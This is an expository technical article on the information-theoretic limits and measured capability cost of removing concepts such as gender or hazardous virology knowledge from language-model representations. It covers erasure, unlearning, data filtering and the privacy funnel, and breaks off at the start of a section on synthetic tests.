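# The capability cost of removing concepts from model representations

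## What is removed, and what counts as a cost

A language model converts each piece of text into representations, which are lists of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and computes its later outputs from them. A fairly simple program can often predict from a representation what the text is about, whether its tone is happy or sad, or the gender of the person it describes. Concept removal means trying to remove one of these pieces of information while keeping the rest. An employer might want this for fairness, and a seller of data might want it for privacy. The developer of a large model might want to remove knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

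Removing a concept from a model's representations usually makes the model less capable, because the numbers that encode the unwanted concept also encode information people need. Information theory sets a lower limit on this loss. The actual loss has to be measured by experiment, and researchers have done this on systems ranging from small text classifiers to language models with billions of parameters.

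### A sensitive attribute and a hazardous subject

A common test case for sensitive attributes comes from online recruiting. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover twenty-eight occupations, of which professor is the most frequent and rapper the least. The researchers removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. In the field's notation, the vector for a biography is the representation X, the occupation is the task Y, and the person's gender is the concept A. The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and recorded it as a binary label, a simplification they acknowledge.

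Gender matters because the classifiers' error rates differ between men and women. With names and pronouns left in the text, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those it recognised. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", the gaps between men and women shrank while accuracy on occupations stayed roughly the same.

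But the scrubbed text still contained information about gender. The researchers trained new classifiers to guess gender from it, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. A classifier based on which words appear was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Words like "husband" and "mother" remained, along with many weaker clues, and deleting every word that correlates with gender would not have been feasible. The researchers compare the problem to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal the candidate's gender.

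In the hazardous case, the aim is to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons from a model that should stay good at biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It sorts biology knowledge into three levels of hazard. General facts, such as what mitochondria do, should be kept. Weapon recipes are too dangerous to include in a public test. The middle level covers expert virology and techniques such as reverse genetics, which includes protocols for reconstructing viruses. This level is the target for removal, in the hope that a model without it cannot reach the recipes either. Some of the knowledge in it also has legitimate uses, such as research on viral vectors for gene therapy.

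The concept A is harder to define here than in the biographies. Each biography has a gender label, but no label marks where general virology ends and dangerous virology begins. Experimenters instead define it with collections of text or questions: a forget set for what should be removed, a retain set for what should stay, and often an adjacent set of subjects that should stay but are close to the forget set. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use medicine as the forget set and track biology as the adjacent subject most likely to be damaged. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. The capability cost measured in such an experiment depends partly on where someone drew the boundaries between the sets.

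### Three ways to remove a concept

The lightest intervention edits the representations without changing the model. An engineer replaces each vector X with Z = f(X), which researchers call concept erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes its use by a company that sells vectors to customers without knowing what tasks they will use them for. The protection works only against people who receive just Z, since anyone with the original text or the model can compute X again. Some methods also fine-tune the model itself so that its vectors contain less of the concept.

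Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model computes. Li and colleagues' method, CUT, pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction when it processes hazardous text, and keeps the model close to its original state on harmless text. A provider can do this after training and before offering the model to the public, so the model will already have learned the subject.

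In the third approach, the model never learns the concept. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology from the training text, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, so that the harmless rest of a document can stay. Either way, the capability cost is whatever else the missing text would have taught. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

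Concept removal differs from two practices with similar names. The first is deleting individual training examples. Machine unlearning developed around the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. When a person asks a company to erase their data, the company wants a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this works on discrete items that can be identified before training, but cannot target a pattern the model learned across many items. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still end up with a model that draws something very like him. Similarly, deleting one woman's biography does not remove the concept of gender. Filtering a whole subject out of the training text also deletes documents, but its target is the subject, and each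 document matters only because it contains material on that subject.

The other practice is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford note that attackers can get at that knowledge with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the refusals) or a little fine-tuning. Refusal training can have its own costs, but they don't come from removing anything.

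### Counting information in bits

To say how much of a concept a representation reveals, researchers use entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy, written H, is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose X is one of four equally likely points, x₁ to x₄. Then H(X) = 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the point. Suppose also that x₁ and x₂ form one group, x₃ and x₄ form another, and the concept A is the group that X belongs to. The groups are equally likely, so H(A) = 1 bit.

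Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once something else is known. Someone who knows the group still has two points to choose between, so H(X|A) = 1 bit. Mutual information is the drop:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Calculating the mutual information in the other direction gives the same result. The point determines the group, so H(A|X) = 0 and H(A) − H(A|X) is again 1 bit. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, which makes it a natural measure of removal. The leakage, I(Z;A), is the information about the concept that remains after the edit, and perfect erasure means I(Z;A) = 0. The kept information, I(Z;X), is how much of the original representation remains.

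An erasure function normally sees the representation and nothing else. It has no access to the person's actual gender, only to whatever traces of it X contains. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write this as a chain, A → X → Z, meaning that once X is fixed, Z has no further connection with A, or I(Z;A|X) = 0. It follows that no edit can raise the leakage above what was there at the start. The proof takes two lines. Split the information that X and Z together hold about A in two different orders:

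I(A;X,Z) = I(A;X) + I(A;Z|X) = I(A;X)

I(A;X,Z) = I(A;Z) + I(A;X|Z) ≥ I(A;Z)

The last step holds because mutual information is never negative. Hence I(Z;A) ≤ I(X;A), which is called the data processing inequality. The same argument with the task Y in place of A gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). An edit can therefore lose information about occupation but never create any, and no later step can use Z alone to recover what was lost. The inequality doesn't apply to information from outside the chain, such as a virology paper fetched by a search tool.

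### Probes, and why a failed one proves little

Nobody can compute I(Z;A) exactly for real representations. The vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and estimates from a limited sample are unreliable. Researchers instead train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from the representation, and measure how well it predicts.

A successful probe sets a minimum on how much information about a concept remains. The neural network guessed gender correctly for 68.2% of the scrubbed biographies. If the two genders are equally common, Fano's inequality, which links the error rate of a guess to the uncertainty behind it, implies that the text contains at least 1 − 0.902 bits about gender, or about a tenth of a bit out of a possible one. The true figure could be a good deal higher, since a better classifier might exist.

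A probe that fails shows only that this kind of probe failed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the point with intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages hold a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. To a reader who cannot break the cipher they are worth nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors. Each predictor f in V turns a representation into probabilities for A, and

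H_V(A|Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[Z](A) that any f in V can reach.

H_V(A) is the same quantity when the predictor does not see the representation. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference, I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z). If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is narrower, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Decryption creates usable information, and any layer of a neural network can too.

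A narrow family of probes can miss information entirely, even in a set of four points. Suppose the points are the corners of a square, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one group and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other. Both groups have the same average position, the centre of the square. A logistic regression probe, which bases its probabilities on a weighted sum of the coordinates, can therefore do no better than give each group a probability of one half at every point, so its usable information is zero. A probe that first multiplies the two coordinates gets 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and recovers the full bit of information about group membership.

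For this reason, researchers describe a representation as guarded against a particular class of probes. A small neural network may recover a concept from a representation that resists every linear probe. The same caution applies to unlearning. Li and colleagues reported that linear probes could not recover the knowledge CUT had removed, but *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies in which a little fine-tuning brought unlearned knowledge back. Fine-tuning text comes from outside the model and may simply teach the subject again, so recovery is stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there when it takes fewer examples.

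### What counts as a cost

There are four measures in common use, and they can disagree.

- Kept information, I(Z;X), in bits. The loss is H(X) − I(Z;X). This measure needs no particular task, which suits an engineer who cannot foresee what others will do with the vectors. It also treats every bit alike, including bits that nobody will ever use.
- Performance on a task Y, as accuracy or as log-loss. Log-loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes are expensive. The lowest log-loss that any predictor can reach from Z is H(Y|Z), and the unavoidable rise after an edit is therefore I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y). Accuracy is cruder and may not move at all while log-loss gets worse.
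- The distance between X and Z, usually squared and averaged. It matters most when the edited vector goes back into the model, whose later layers learned to work with unedited ones. Rotating the whole space can move almost every vector a long way and destroy no information at all.
- Loss-matched compute, the training compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the altered one. Suppose a filtered model trained with ten units of compute predicts biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one. The filter has then caused a tenfold slowdown in biology. On the forget set a large slowdown is the aim, and on the retain set it is the cost.

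AI safety researchers call the broader category of such costs the alignment tax. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines it as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, whether in performance, development effort or time. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measures the performance part as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target.

The removal target must be fixed because a cost means little without knowing how much of the concept was removed. An edit that does nothing has no cost, while one that replaces every vector with the same constant erases the concept along with everything else. Between these extremes, the cost alone can't distinguish a good edit from a useless one. In the earlier example with four points, one edit could replace each point with the name of its group, and another could replace it with its place in the group,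 first or second. Both edits keep exactly 1 of the original 2 bits, but the first keeps the whole concept and the second removes it completely.

The scrubbed biographies are a milder case of the same thing. Deleting names and pronouns barely reduced occupation accuracy, but a classifier could still guess gender 68.2% of the time, so the result is no evidence that gender can be removed with little loss of accuracy. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) address this by plotting task accuracy against leakage at every step of the erasure, instead of measuring only at the end. This allows two methods to be compared at equal leakage. They measure leakage by the best score among several nonlinear probes, compared with the score from always guessing the more common group. The choice of probe matters as much as the curve, since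 a linear probe would have rated the concept in the square of four points as perfectly erased even before any editing.

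## The privacy funnel: the least that perfect removal can cost

Plotting accuracy against leakage, as Akbari and colleagues do, lets an engineer rank the erasure methods that exist, but leaves open how much better a future method could be. Answering that takes a limit that holds for every possible edit. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, set out the problem that defines this limit. They consider a user who sends data to an analyst in return for a personalised service. The data also hint at something the user wants to keep private, so the user sends an altered version instead. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, give the example of film ratings sent in return for recommendations, where the ratings hint at the user's politics. In the notation used here, the ratings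 are X, the politics are A and the altered version is Z. The privacy funnel is the least leakage possible when Z must keep at least u bits about X:

ε(u) = min I(Z;A), over all edits with I(Z;X) ≥ u.

The minimum covers random edits as well as fixed ones. For each x, a random edit draws Z from the probabilities P(z|x). Both kinds of edit use only X, so the chain A → X → Z still holds.

### Why both sides come out in bits

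Makhdoumi and colleagues don't simply assume that mutual information is the right measure. They derive it from log-loss. Suppose the analyst holds a belief about A in the form of a probability distribution q, and pays −log₂ q(a) when the true value turns out to be a. Before seeing Z, the average payment is H(A) + D(p‖q), where p is the true distribution of A and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the lowest average the analyst can reach is H(A). After seeing Z it is H(A|Z), by the same argument. The analyst's gain from seeing Z is therefore

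H(A) − H(A|Z) = I(Z;A).

The calculation for usefulness is almost identical. The minimum average log-loss when reconstructing X from Z is H(X|Z). Requiring this minimum to be at most d is the same as requiring I(Z;X) ≥ H(X) − d, which is the funnel's constraint with u = H(X) − d.

A snoop may of course care about something other than log-loss, such as the number of wrong guesses. Makhdoumi and colleagues proved that low leakage protects against these snoops too. If the snoop's cost always lies between −L and L, seeing Z can reduce its average by at most

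2√2 · L · √I(Z;A),

with the leakage in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The proof compares the snoop's best probabilities for A before and after seeing Z. When the two sets of probabilities are close, no bounded cost can improve by much, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality guarantees that they are close when the divergence between them is small.

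If each wrong guess counts as a loss of 1, then L = 1, and a leakage of 0.0001 bits limits the improvement in guessing to about 2.4 percentage points, whatever classifier and computing power the snoop uses. A failed probe doesn't establish any such limit. Because of the square root, though, the guarantee weakens quickly as leakage grows, and at 0.01 bits the limit is about 24 points. At 0.05 bits it is above 50 points, which is useless for a concept with two equally common values, since a snoop who starts at 50% accuracy can't improve by more than 50 points anyway. The scrubbed biographies contain at least a tenth of a bit about gender, so the theorem gives no useful limit for them.

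The funnel resembles an older problem with the opposite aim, the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999. There, A is something worth predicting, and the task is to compress X as far as possible while keeping enough information about A, so one minimises I(Z;X) subject to I(Z;A) ≥ c. In *Bottleneck Problems* (2020), Asoodeh and Calmon plot each possible edit as a point, with I(Z;X) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;A) on the vertical axis. The points fill a convex region. Its upper edge is the bottleneck, where someone designing a compact gender classifier would want to be, and its lower edge is the funnel, the target for someone erasing gender.

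### Why the funnel is hard to compute

An optimisation problem is usually manageable if it is convex, which requires that any blend of two permitted solutions also be permitted. The privacy funnel does not meet this requirement. Suppose X has two equally likely values. One edit leaves them alone and another swaps them, so each keeps the full bit of information about X. Averaging the two edits' probability tables is equivalent to tossing a fair coin in secret to decide whether to swap, which makes the output independent of X. With u set at 1 bit, both edits satisfy the constraint but their blend does not. A search over edits can therefore get stuck at one that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

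There is probably no efficient way to compute the funnel in general. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) proved in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* that no algorithm can compute it in polynomial time for every input unless P = NP. Even approximating it to within an error of order 1/n², where n is the number of possible values of X, is equally hard. Their proof converts the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another, into a question about a funnel. This result concerns the worst case, so particular funnels can still be easy to compute.

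Makhdoumi and colleagues used a greedy algorithm. It starts with Z = X, so that every value of X has its own output. At each step, it merges the two outputs whose merger reduces leakage the most, excluding any merger that would push the kept information below u. It stops when no permitted merger remains.

In the four-point example from earlier, the concept separates x₁ and x₂ from x₃ and x₄. Merging x₁ with x₂ wouldn't reduce leakage, because the output would still reveal the group. Merging x₁ with x₃ cuts leakage from 1 bit to 0.5 and kept information from 2 bits to 1.5. If u = 1, the algorithm can then merge x₂ with x₄, which brings leakage to zero with exactly 1 bit kept, and no edit can do better. But choosing the best available merger at each step doesn't always give the best final result. With u = 1.2, the algorithm has to stop after one merger, with 0.5 bits of leakage, while a random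 edit could get down to 0.2.

Makhdoumi and colleagues tested the algorithm on records from the 1994 United States census. The private data were a person's age band and whether they earned more than $50,000, and the data for release were age band, gender and education. They also ran a version modified to find high leakage at the same level of kept information. The gap between the two curves gives an idea of how much more an edit could leak if it were chosen without regard to privacy, since such an edit might fall anywhere between them.

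### Two straight lines around the funnel

Even when nobody can compute the funnel, two simple formulas confine it. Calmon and colleagues proved that for every u from 0 to H(X),

max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A;X) / H(X).

The lower bound comes from splitting up the kept information. Since Z depends on A only through X, adding A to X tells us nothing more about Z, and the chain rule gives

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A,X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

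So each kept bit either reveals something about the concept or distinguishes between representations that share the same concept value. There is only a limited supply of the latter kind, because

I(Z;X|A) = H(X|A) − H(X|A,Z) ≤ H(X|A).

It follows that I(Z;A) ≥ I(Z;X) − H(X|A) ≥ u − H(X|A). The formula includes a zero because leakage can't be negative. Bruno and Vaccaro note that the first inequality becomes an equality exactly when H(X|A,Z) = 0, meaning that someone who knew the edited vector and the concept could reconstruct the original perfectly.

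The upper bound comes from an edit that releases X unchanged with probability λ and releases a blank otherwise. The choice doesn't depend on X, and the recipient can see which was released, so I(Z;X) = λH(X) and I(Z;A) = λI(A;X). Choosing λ = u/H(X) keeps exactly u bits and leaks u · I(A;X)/H(X), so the minimum leakage is at most this amount. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* at one point describes this amount as the minimum leakage, but the paper's lemma establishes it only as an upper bound on the minimum.

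We can also choose at random between any two edits and announce which one we used. The kept information and the leakage are then exact weighted averages of the two edits' values, which isn't the case when the coin is secret. The curve ε(u) is therefore convex, even though finding it is a non-convex optimization problem.

Releasing either X or a blank also shows a weakness of leakage as a measure of privacy. If a company publishes the full records of one in every hundred customers and blanks the rest, a one-bit concept that the records fully reveal leaks only 0.01 bits on average, even though the customers whose records are published have no protection.

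Neither line can be improved without further assumptions, because Calmon and colleagues give cases that lie exactly on each. If X consists of the concept plus something independent of it, an edit can drop the concept alone, and the funnel follows the lower line. If A determines X, every bit about X is also a bit about A, and the funnel follows the upper line, ε(u) = u. This would happen, for example, if A identified the individual person and X were a record computed from that person's identity.

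### The price of perfect erasure

With zero leakage, the lower bound becomes I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A). Perfect erasure therefore loses at least

H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A) bits.

Removing a concept perfectly means losing at least as many bits as the representation carries about it. For a concept with K values, this minimum loss can't exceed log₂ K, because I(X;A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ K. It is at most 1 bit for a binary gender label and at most 4.8 bits for a label with one value for each of the twenty-eight occupations in *Bias in Bios*. The limit is lower when some values are more common than others. If 14.6% of the people are women, as among the surgeons in the test data, the gender label has an entropy of 0.6 bits, so the minimum loss is at most 0.6 bits.

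These amounts are small. Suppose a system uses 65,536 equally likely vectors, so that H(X) = 16 bits, and each vector reveals one of two equally common genders. Under the bound, perfect erasure could keep 15 of the 16 bits. Erasing a hazardous subject can require losing far more, depending on how one defines it. A label for whether a text concerns dangerous virology has two values, so erasing it requires losing at most one bit. But if the concept is what the text says about virology, it has an enormous number of values, and the limit of log₂ K bits no longer guarantees a small loss.

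In the four-point example, H(X) = 2, I(A;X) = 1 and H(X|A) = 1, so the bounds are max{0, u − 1} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u/2. The table compares the lower bound with the leakage from releasing X or a blank.

| Kept information u (bits) | Lower bound on leakage | Leakage from releasing X or a blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

Here the lower bound equals the true funnel. Replacing each point with its place in its group keeps 1 bit and leaks nothing. To keep 1.5 bits, one can toss a fair coin to decide whether to release the place in the group or the full point, and announce the result of the toss. This leaks half a bit on average. Perfect erasure loses exactly 1 bit, which equals I(X;A).

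Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, study the same trade-off from the other direction. Their rate-privacy function g(ε) is the most information an edit can keep when leakage may not exceed ε. It carries the same content as the funnel, with the axes exchanged, and the bounds become

ε · H(X) / I(A;X) ≤ g(ε) ≤ H(X|A) + ε

for ε between 0 and I(A;X). This form is handy for someone deciding whether to tolerate a little leakage. In the four-point example g(ε) = 1 + ε, so allowing a tenth of a bit of leakage brings back only a tenth of a bit of information. The bargain can be much better when perfect erasure would destroy everything.

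### When the representation only hints at the concept

In the four-point example, X determines the concept. Real representations often give only a probability for the concept, as the scrubbed biographies do for gender. The lower bound still holds, but perfect erasure can require removing far more information than I(X;A).

Suppose A is a fair coin toss and X is a noisy copy of it that is right 90% of the time. Then H(X) = 1, H(X|A) = 0.47 and I(X;A) = 0.53. Asoodeh and colleagues proved that if X has only two values and is correlated with A, any Z that carries information about X also leaks information about A. Perfect erasure therefore removes the whole bit, even though the bound would permit an edit that keeps 0.47 bits and leaks nothing. Asoodeh and colleagues also show that the upper line is exact in a symmetric case like this one, so no edit does better than releasing X or a blank, and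 kept information rises by about 1.9 bits for each bit of leakage allowed.

To find out when a free release is possible, Calmon and colleagues use principal inertia components, which break the dependence between X and A into separate parts. Take a numerical function f of the representation and another, g, of the concept, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The largest component is

λ₁ = max (E[f(X)g(A)])²,

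the square of the highest correlation that any such pair can achieve. For the next component one repeats the search using only functions uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. When X has no more possible values than A, the smallest component measures how well the concept predicts the aspect of X that it predicts worst. In the noisy coin there is only one component, and it equals 0.8² = 0.64.

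If the smallest component is zero, some function f varies with X but averages zero within every concept group. We can use f to build a private release. Let Z be 1 with probability ½ − cf(x) and 2 with probability ½ + cf(x), where c is a positive constant small enough to keep both probabilities between 0 and 1. Because f averages zero within each group, Z is 1 exactly half the time whatever the value of A. Z is therefore independent of A but still carries information about X. Calmon and colleagues also proved the converse. If X has no more values than A and the smallest component is above zero, every release that carries information about X also reveals something about A.

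A suitable f always exists when X has more possible values than A. Requiring f to average zero in each of K groups gives K linear equations, with one unknown for each value of X. There are more unknowns than equations, so there is a solution other than f = 0. Calmon and colleagues give an example in which X does not determine A. A is a fair bit, and X equals A half the time and a blank symbol otherwise. X could be, for instance, a short text that contains "he", "she" or no pronoun. An edit can preserve whether there is a pronoun without revealing which one. This keeps 1 bit and leaks nothing, and no perfect edit could keep more, because H(X|A) is also 1 bit.

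Real representations have far more possible values than a gender label, so by this argument some information can always be released without leakage. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the amount will be large. The counting argument also depends on X having a finite number of values. *On Perfect Privacy*, a 2017 paper, reduces the search for the best zero-leakage edit to a linear program in the finite case. It also considers a concept and a representation that are jointly Gaussian, meaning that together they follow a bell-shaped distribution. In that case, an edit that uses only X can't release anything without leaking information about A. With a correlation of 0.5, X reveals just 0.21 bits about A, but perfect erasure has to destroy all of X. The problem disappears if the edit can use A as well, because it can then subtract the part of X that A predicts and release the rest.

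Editing many records together can also help. Calmon and colleagues show that the smallest component for n independent pairs of A and X is the single-pair value raised to the power n. For ten of the noisy coins, that is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.012. Some joint edit can therefore leak close to 0.012 bits or less for each bit it keeps, though perhaps only if it keeps very little.

### What a kept bit is worth

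The amount of information kept doesn't depend on which distinctions between values of X matter. In the four-point example, one perfect edit merges x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, while another merges x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃. Both leak nothing and keep 1 bit, so they are equal by the funnel's measure. But a task that requires telling x₁ and x₃ apart from x₂ and x₄ can be done perfectly after the first edit and only by guessing after the second. Telling x₁ and x₂ apart from x₃ and x₄ is impossible after either edit, because that distinction is the concept being removed.

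Counting bits doesn't measure how useful each one is, so it also makes the one-bit loss from removing gender look more reassuring than it should. An edit that keeps 15 of 16 bits keeps 94% of the information, but a particular task might depend on the missing bit.

One option is to count only information about a named task, Y. In *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) maximise I(Z;Y) while requiring zero leakage and limiting I(Z;X). A constant Z always meets these conditions but is useless, so they call perfect privacy nontrivial only if some Z depends on Y and is independent of A. This condition is harder to meet than keeping some information about X. The approach also requires knowing the task in advance, and a company selling general-purpose vectors doesn't know how they will be used.

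The measure is also difficult to use in practice. Asoodeh and Calmon point out that mutual information can be infinite in a deterministic neural network, in which case a loss of one bit is meaningless. With the popular estimators based on neural networks, the variance of an estimate can also grow exponentially with the true value. This is a particular problem for I(Z;X), which a good edit should keep large. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids these problems in its synthetic tests by using a finite set of points and training a classifier to identify the original point from the edited one. For real embeddings, it instead measures usefulness by the squared error of a neural network that reconstructs X from Z. The funnel's bounds do not directly limit this error.

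## When the bound can be reached

Perfect erasure can keep at most H(X|A) bits of a representation, but for some data no perfect edit comes close to that bound. With the noisy coin, for example, no perfect edit keeps any information. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues look for data on which an edit can keep the full H(X|A) bits and leak nothing, and they call the edits they derive perfect erasure functions.

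### Matching the groups point by point

The derivation assumes that the number of possible vectors is finite and larger than the number of values the concept can take. It also assumes that each vector can occur with only one value of the concept, so X determines A. Word embeddings come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, since a language has finitely many words and each has one vector. The scrubbed biographies don't, because the same text could describe a man or a woman.

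The bound is easiest to reach when every group has the same list of probabilities, perhaps in a different order. Suppose there are three groups of four vectors each, and within each group the vectors have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The edit replaces the most likely vector of every group with one shared output, the second most likely with another, and so on. Each output then has the same probability in all three groups, so Z carries no information about A. The group and the output together still identify the original vector, so H(X|A,Z) is zero, which is the condition for keeping all H(X|A) bits, or 1.85 bits here.

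When the lists differ, one-to-one matching no longer works. Suppose the four points again form two equally common groups, but x₁ and x₂ each have probability 0.5 within the first group, while x₃ has 0.9 and x₄ has 0.1 within the second. The uncertainty is 1 bit within the first group and 0.47 bits within the second, so H(X|A) is their average, 0.73 bits.

For such cases, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose a common output distribution Q and split each vector's probability among the outputs so that every group's outputs follow Q. A table describes the split, with the vectors' probabilities as row totals and Q as column totals. Such a table is a coupling of the two distributions. If P is the group's distribution, the output keeps

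H(P) + H(Q) − H(table)

bits about which vector of the group it came from. The best table is therefore the one with the lowest entropy, the minimum-entropy coupling. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm gets within 0.53 bits.

With Q = (0.5, 0.5), the inputs in the first group map one to one to the outputs, so the group keeps its full bit. In the second group, x₃ has probability 0.9, which must be split into 0.5 on the first output and 0.4 on the second. All of x₄'s 0.1 goes to the second output. The joint distribution of inputs and outputs then has an entropy of 1.36 bits, so the group keeps 0.47 + 1 − 1.36 = 0.11 bits. The average over the two groups is 0.55 bits. Using the second group's distribution for Q instead would lower the average to 0.29 bits.

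### Unequal groups can reach the bound too

The paper states that unequal groups cannot reach the bound. The conference slides for *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* go further, and say that perfect erasure is feasible "if and only if" the groups' distributions are permutations of one another. Both statements are too strong. In the example, adding a third output is enough to keep all 0.73 bits:

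| Point | Probability in its group | Part sent to z₁ | Part sent to z₂ | Part sent to z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (first group) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ (first group) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| x₃ (second group) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| x₄ (second group) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Both groups produce the three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the leakage is zero. Within each group, every output comes from a single point, so H(X|A,Z) = 0 and the edit keeps H(X|A) bits of information about X. Calculating this directly gives the same amount, since Z has 1.36 bits of entropy and 0.63 of them are random noise from the edit, which leaves 0.73 bits about X.

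The paper wrongly concludes from H(X|A,Z) = 0 that the edit must be one-to-one within each group. The lemma behind that step assumes Z is a fixed function of X. A random edit can map one point to several outputs and still satisfy H(X|A,Z) = 0, provided that no two points in the same group share an output. The paper's own method for unequal groups is random, so the lemma doesn't apply to it.

The claim is correct for fixed edits. A fixed edit that leaks nothing must send the same share of both groups to each output. In this example, an output can receive a share of 0, 0.5 or 1 of the first group, and 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1 of the second. Only 0 and 1 appear in both lists, so the edit must send every point to the same output and therefore keeps no information.

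The three-output edit is an instance of a general construction. The construction represents each group as a bar of length 1, divided into one piece per point, with each piece as long as its point's probability. It then replaces each point with a random position inside its piece. In every group, the position is equally likely to fall anywhere along the bar, so it reveals nothing about A. Together with the group, it identifies the point. It is enough to cut the bar wherever any group has a boundary and release the number of the segment containing the position, instead of the exact position. In the example, the cuts fall at 0.5 and 0.9, which gives segments of length 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. There are never more segments than original vectors.

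Information theorists call this result the functional representation lemma. For any X and A, it guarantees a variable Z that is independent of A and that, together with A, determines X. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) traces the lemma's use back to early work on communication networks. Producing Z generally requires both X and A. But when X determines A, an edit can compute A from X, so the bound can be reached with access to X alone for all finite groups that don't overlap.

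The linear program in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) leads to the same answer. When the groups don't overlap, the best edit ensures that each output can come from exactly one vector in each group. Given the output, the only uncertainty about X is which group it came from, so the edit keeps H(X) − H(A) of the information about X, which equals H(X|A) when X determines A.

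The same holds when some leakage is acceptable. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) reports that when X determines A, the best edit with leakage ε keeps exactly H(X|A) + ε bits. The construction, from *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (2022), adds randomized response to the perfect edit. One can release A alongside Z with a small probability, and a blank otherwise. When X determines A, the lower line around the privacy funnel therefore coincides with the funnel.

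Overlap between the groups can put the bound out of reach. In an example from Rassouli and Gündüz, X takes four values with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and the chance that a two-valued concept takes its first value is 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. X has 1.75 bits of entropy and carries only 0.13 bits about the concept, so the bound allows an edit to keep up to 1.62 bits. (The paper gives 1.31, but its probabilities yield 1.62.) The best perfect edit keeps about 0.9 bits.

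An edit that uses the concept as well as the representation can get closer to the bound. Li and El Gamal proved a stronger form of the lemma, which implies that some such edit falls at most log₂(I(X;A) + 1) + 4 bits short of H(X|A). This guarantee isn't useful for a gender label, which contains less than 4 bits. But if a representation carries 1,000 bits about a hazardous subject, the shortfall need be at most 14 bits. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (2026) shows that the logarithmic term is unavoidable in the worst case.

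### Tests on synthetic and real vectors

To compare perfect erasure functions with earlier methods, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues drew random points in three dimensions, assigned them to two groups, and sampled 10,000 vectors from each group. They used classifiers to estimate both leakage and the information kept.

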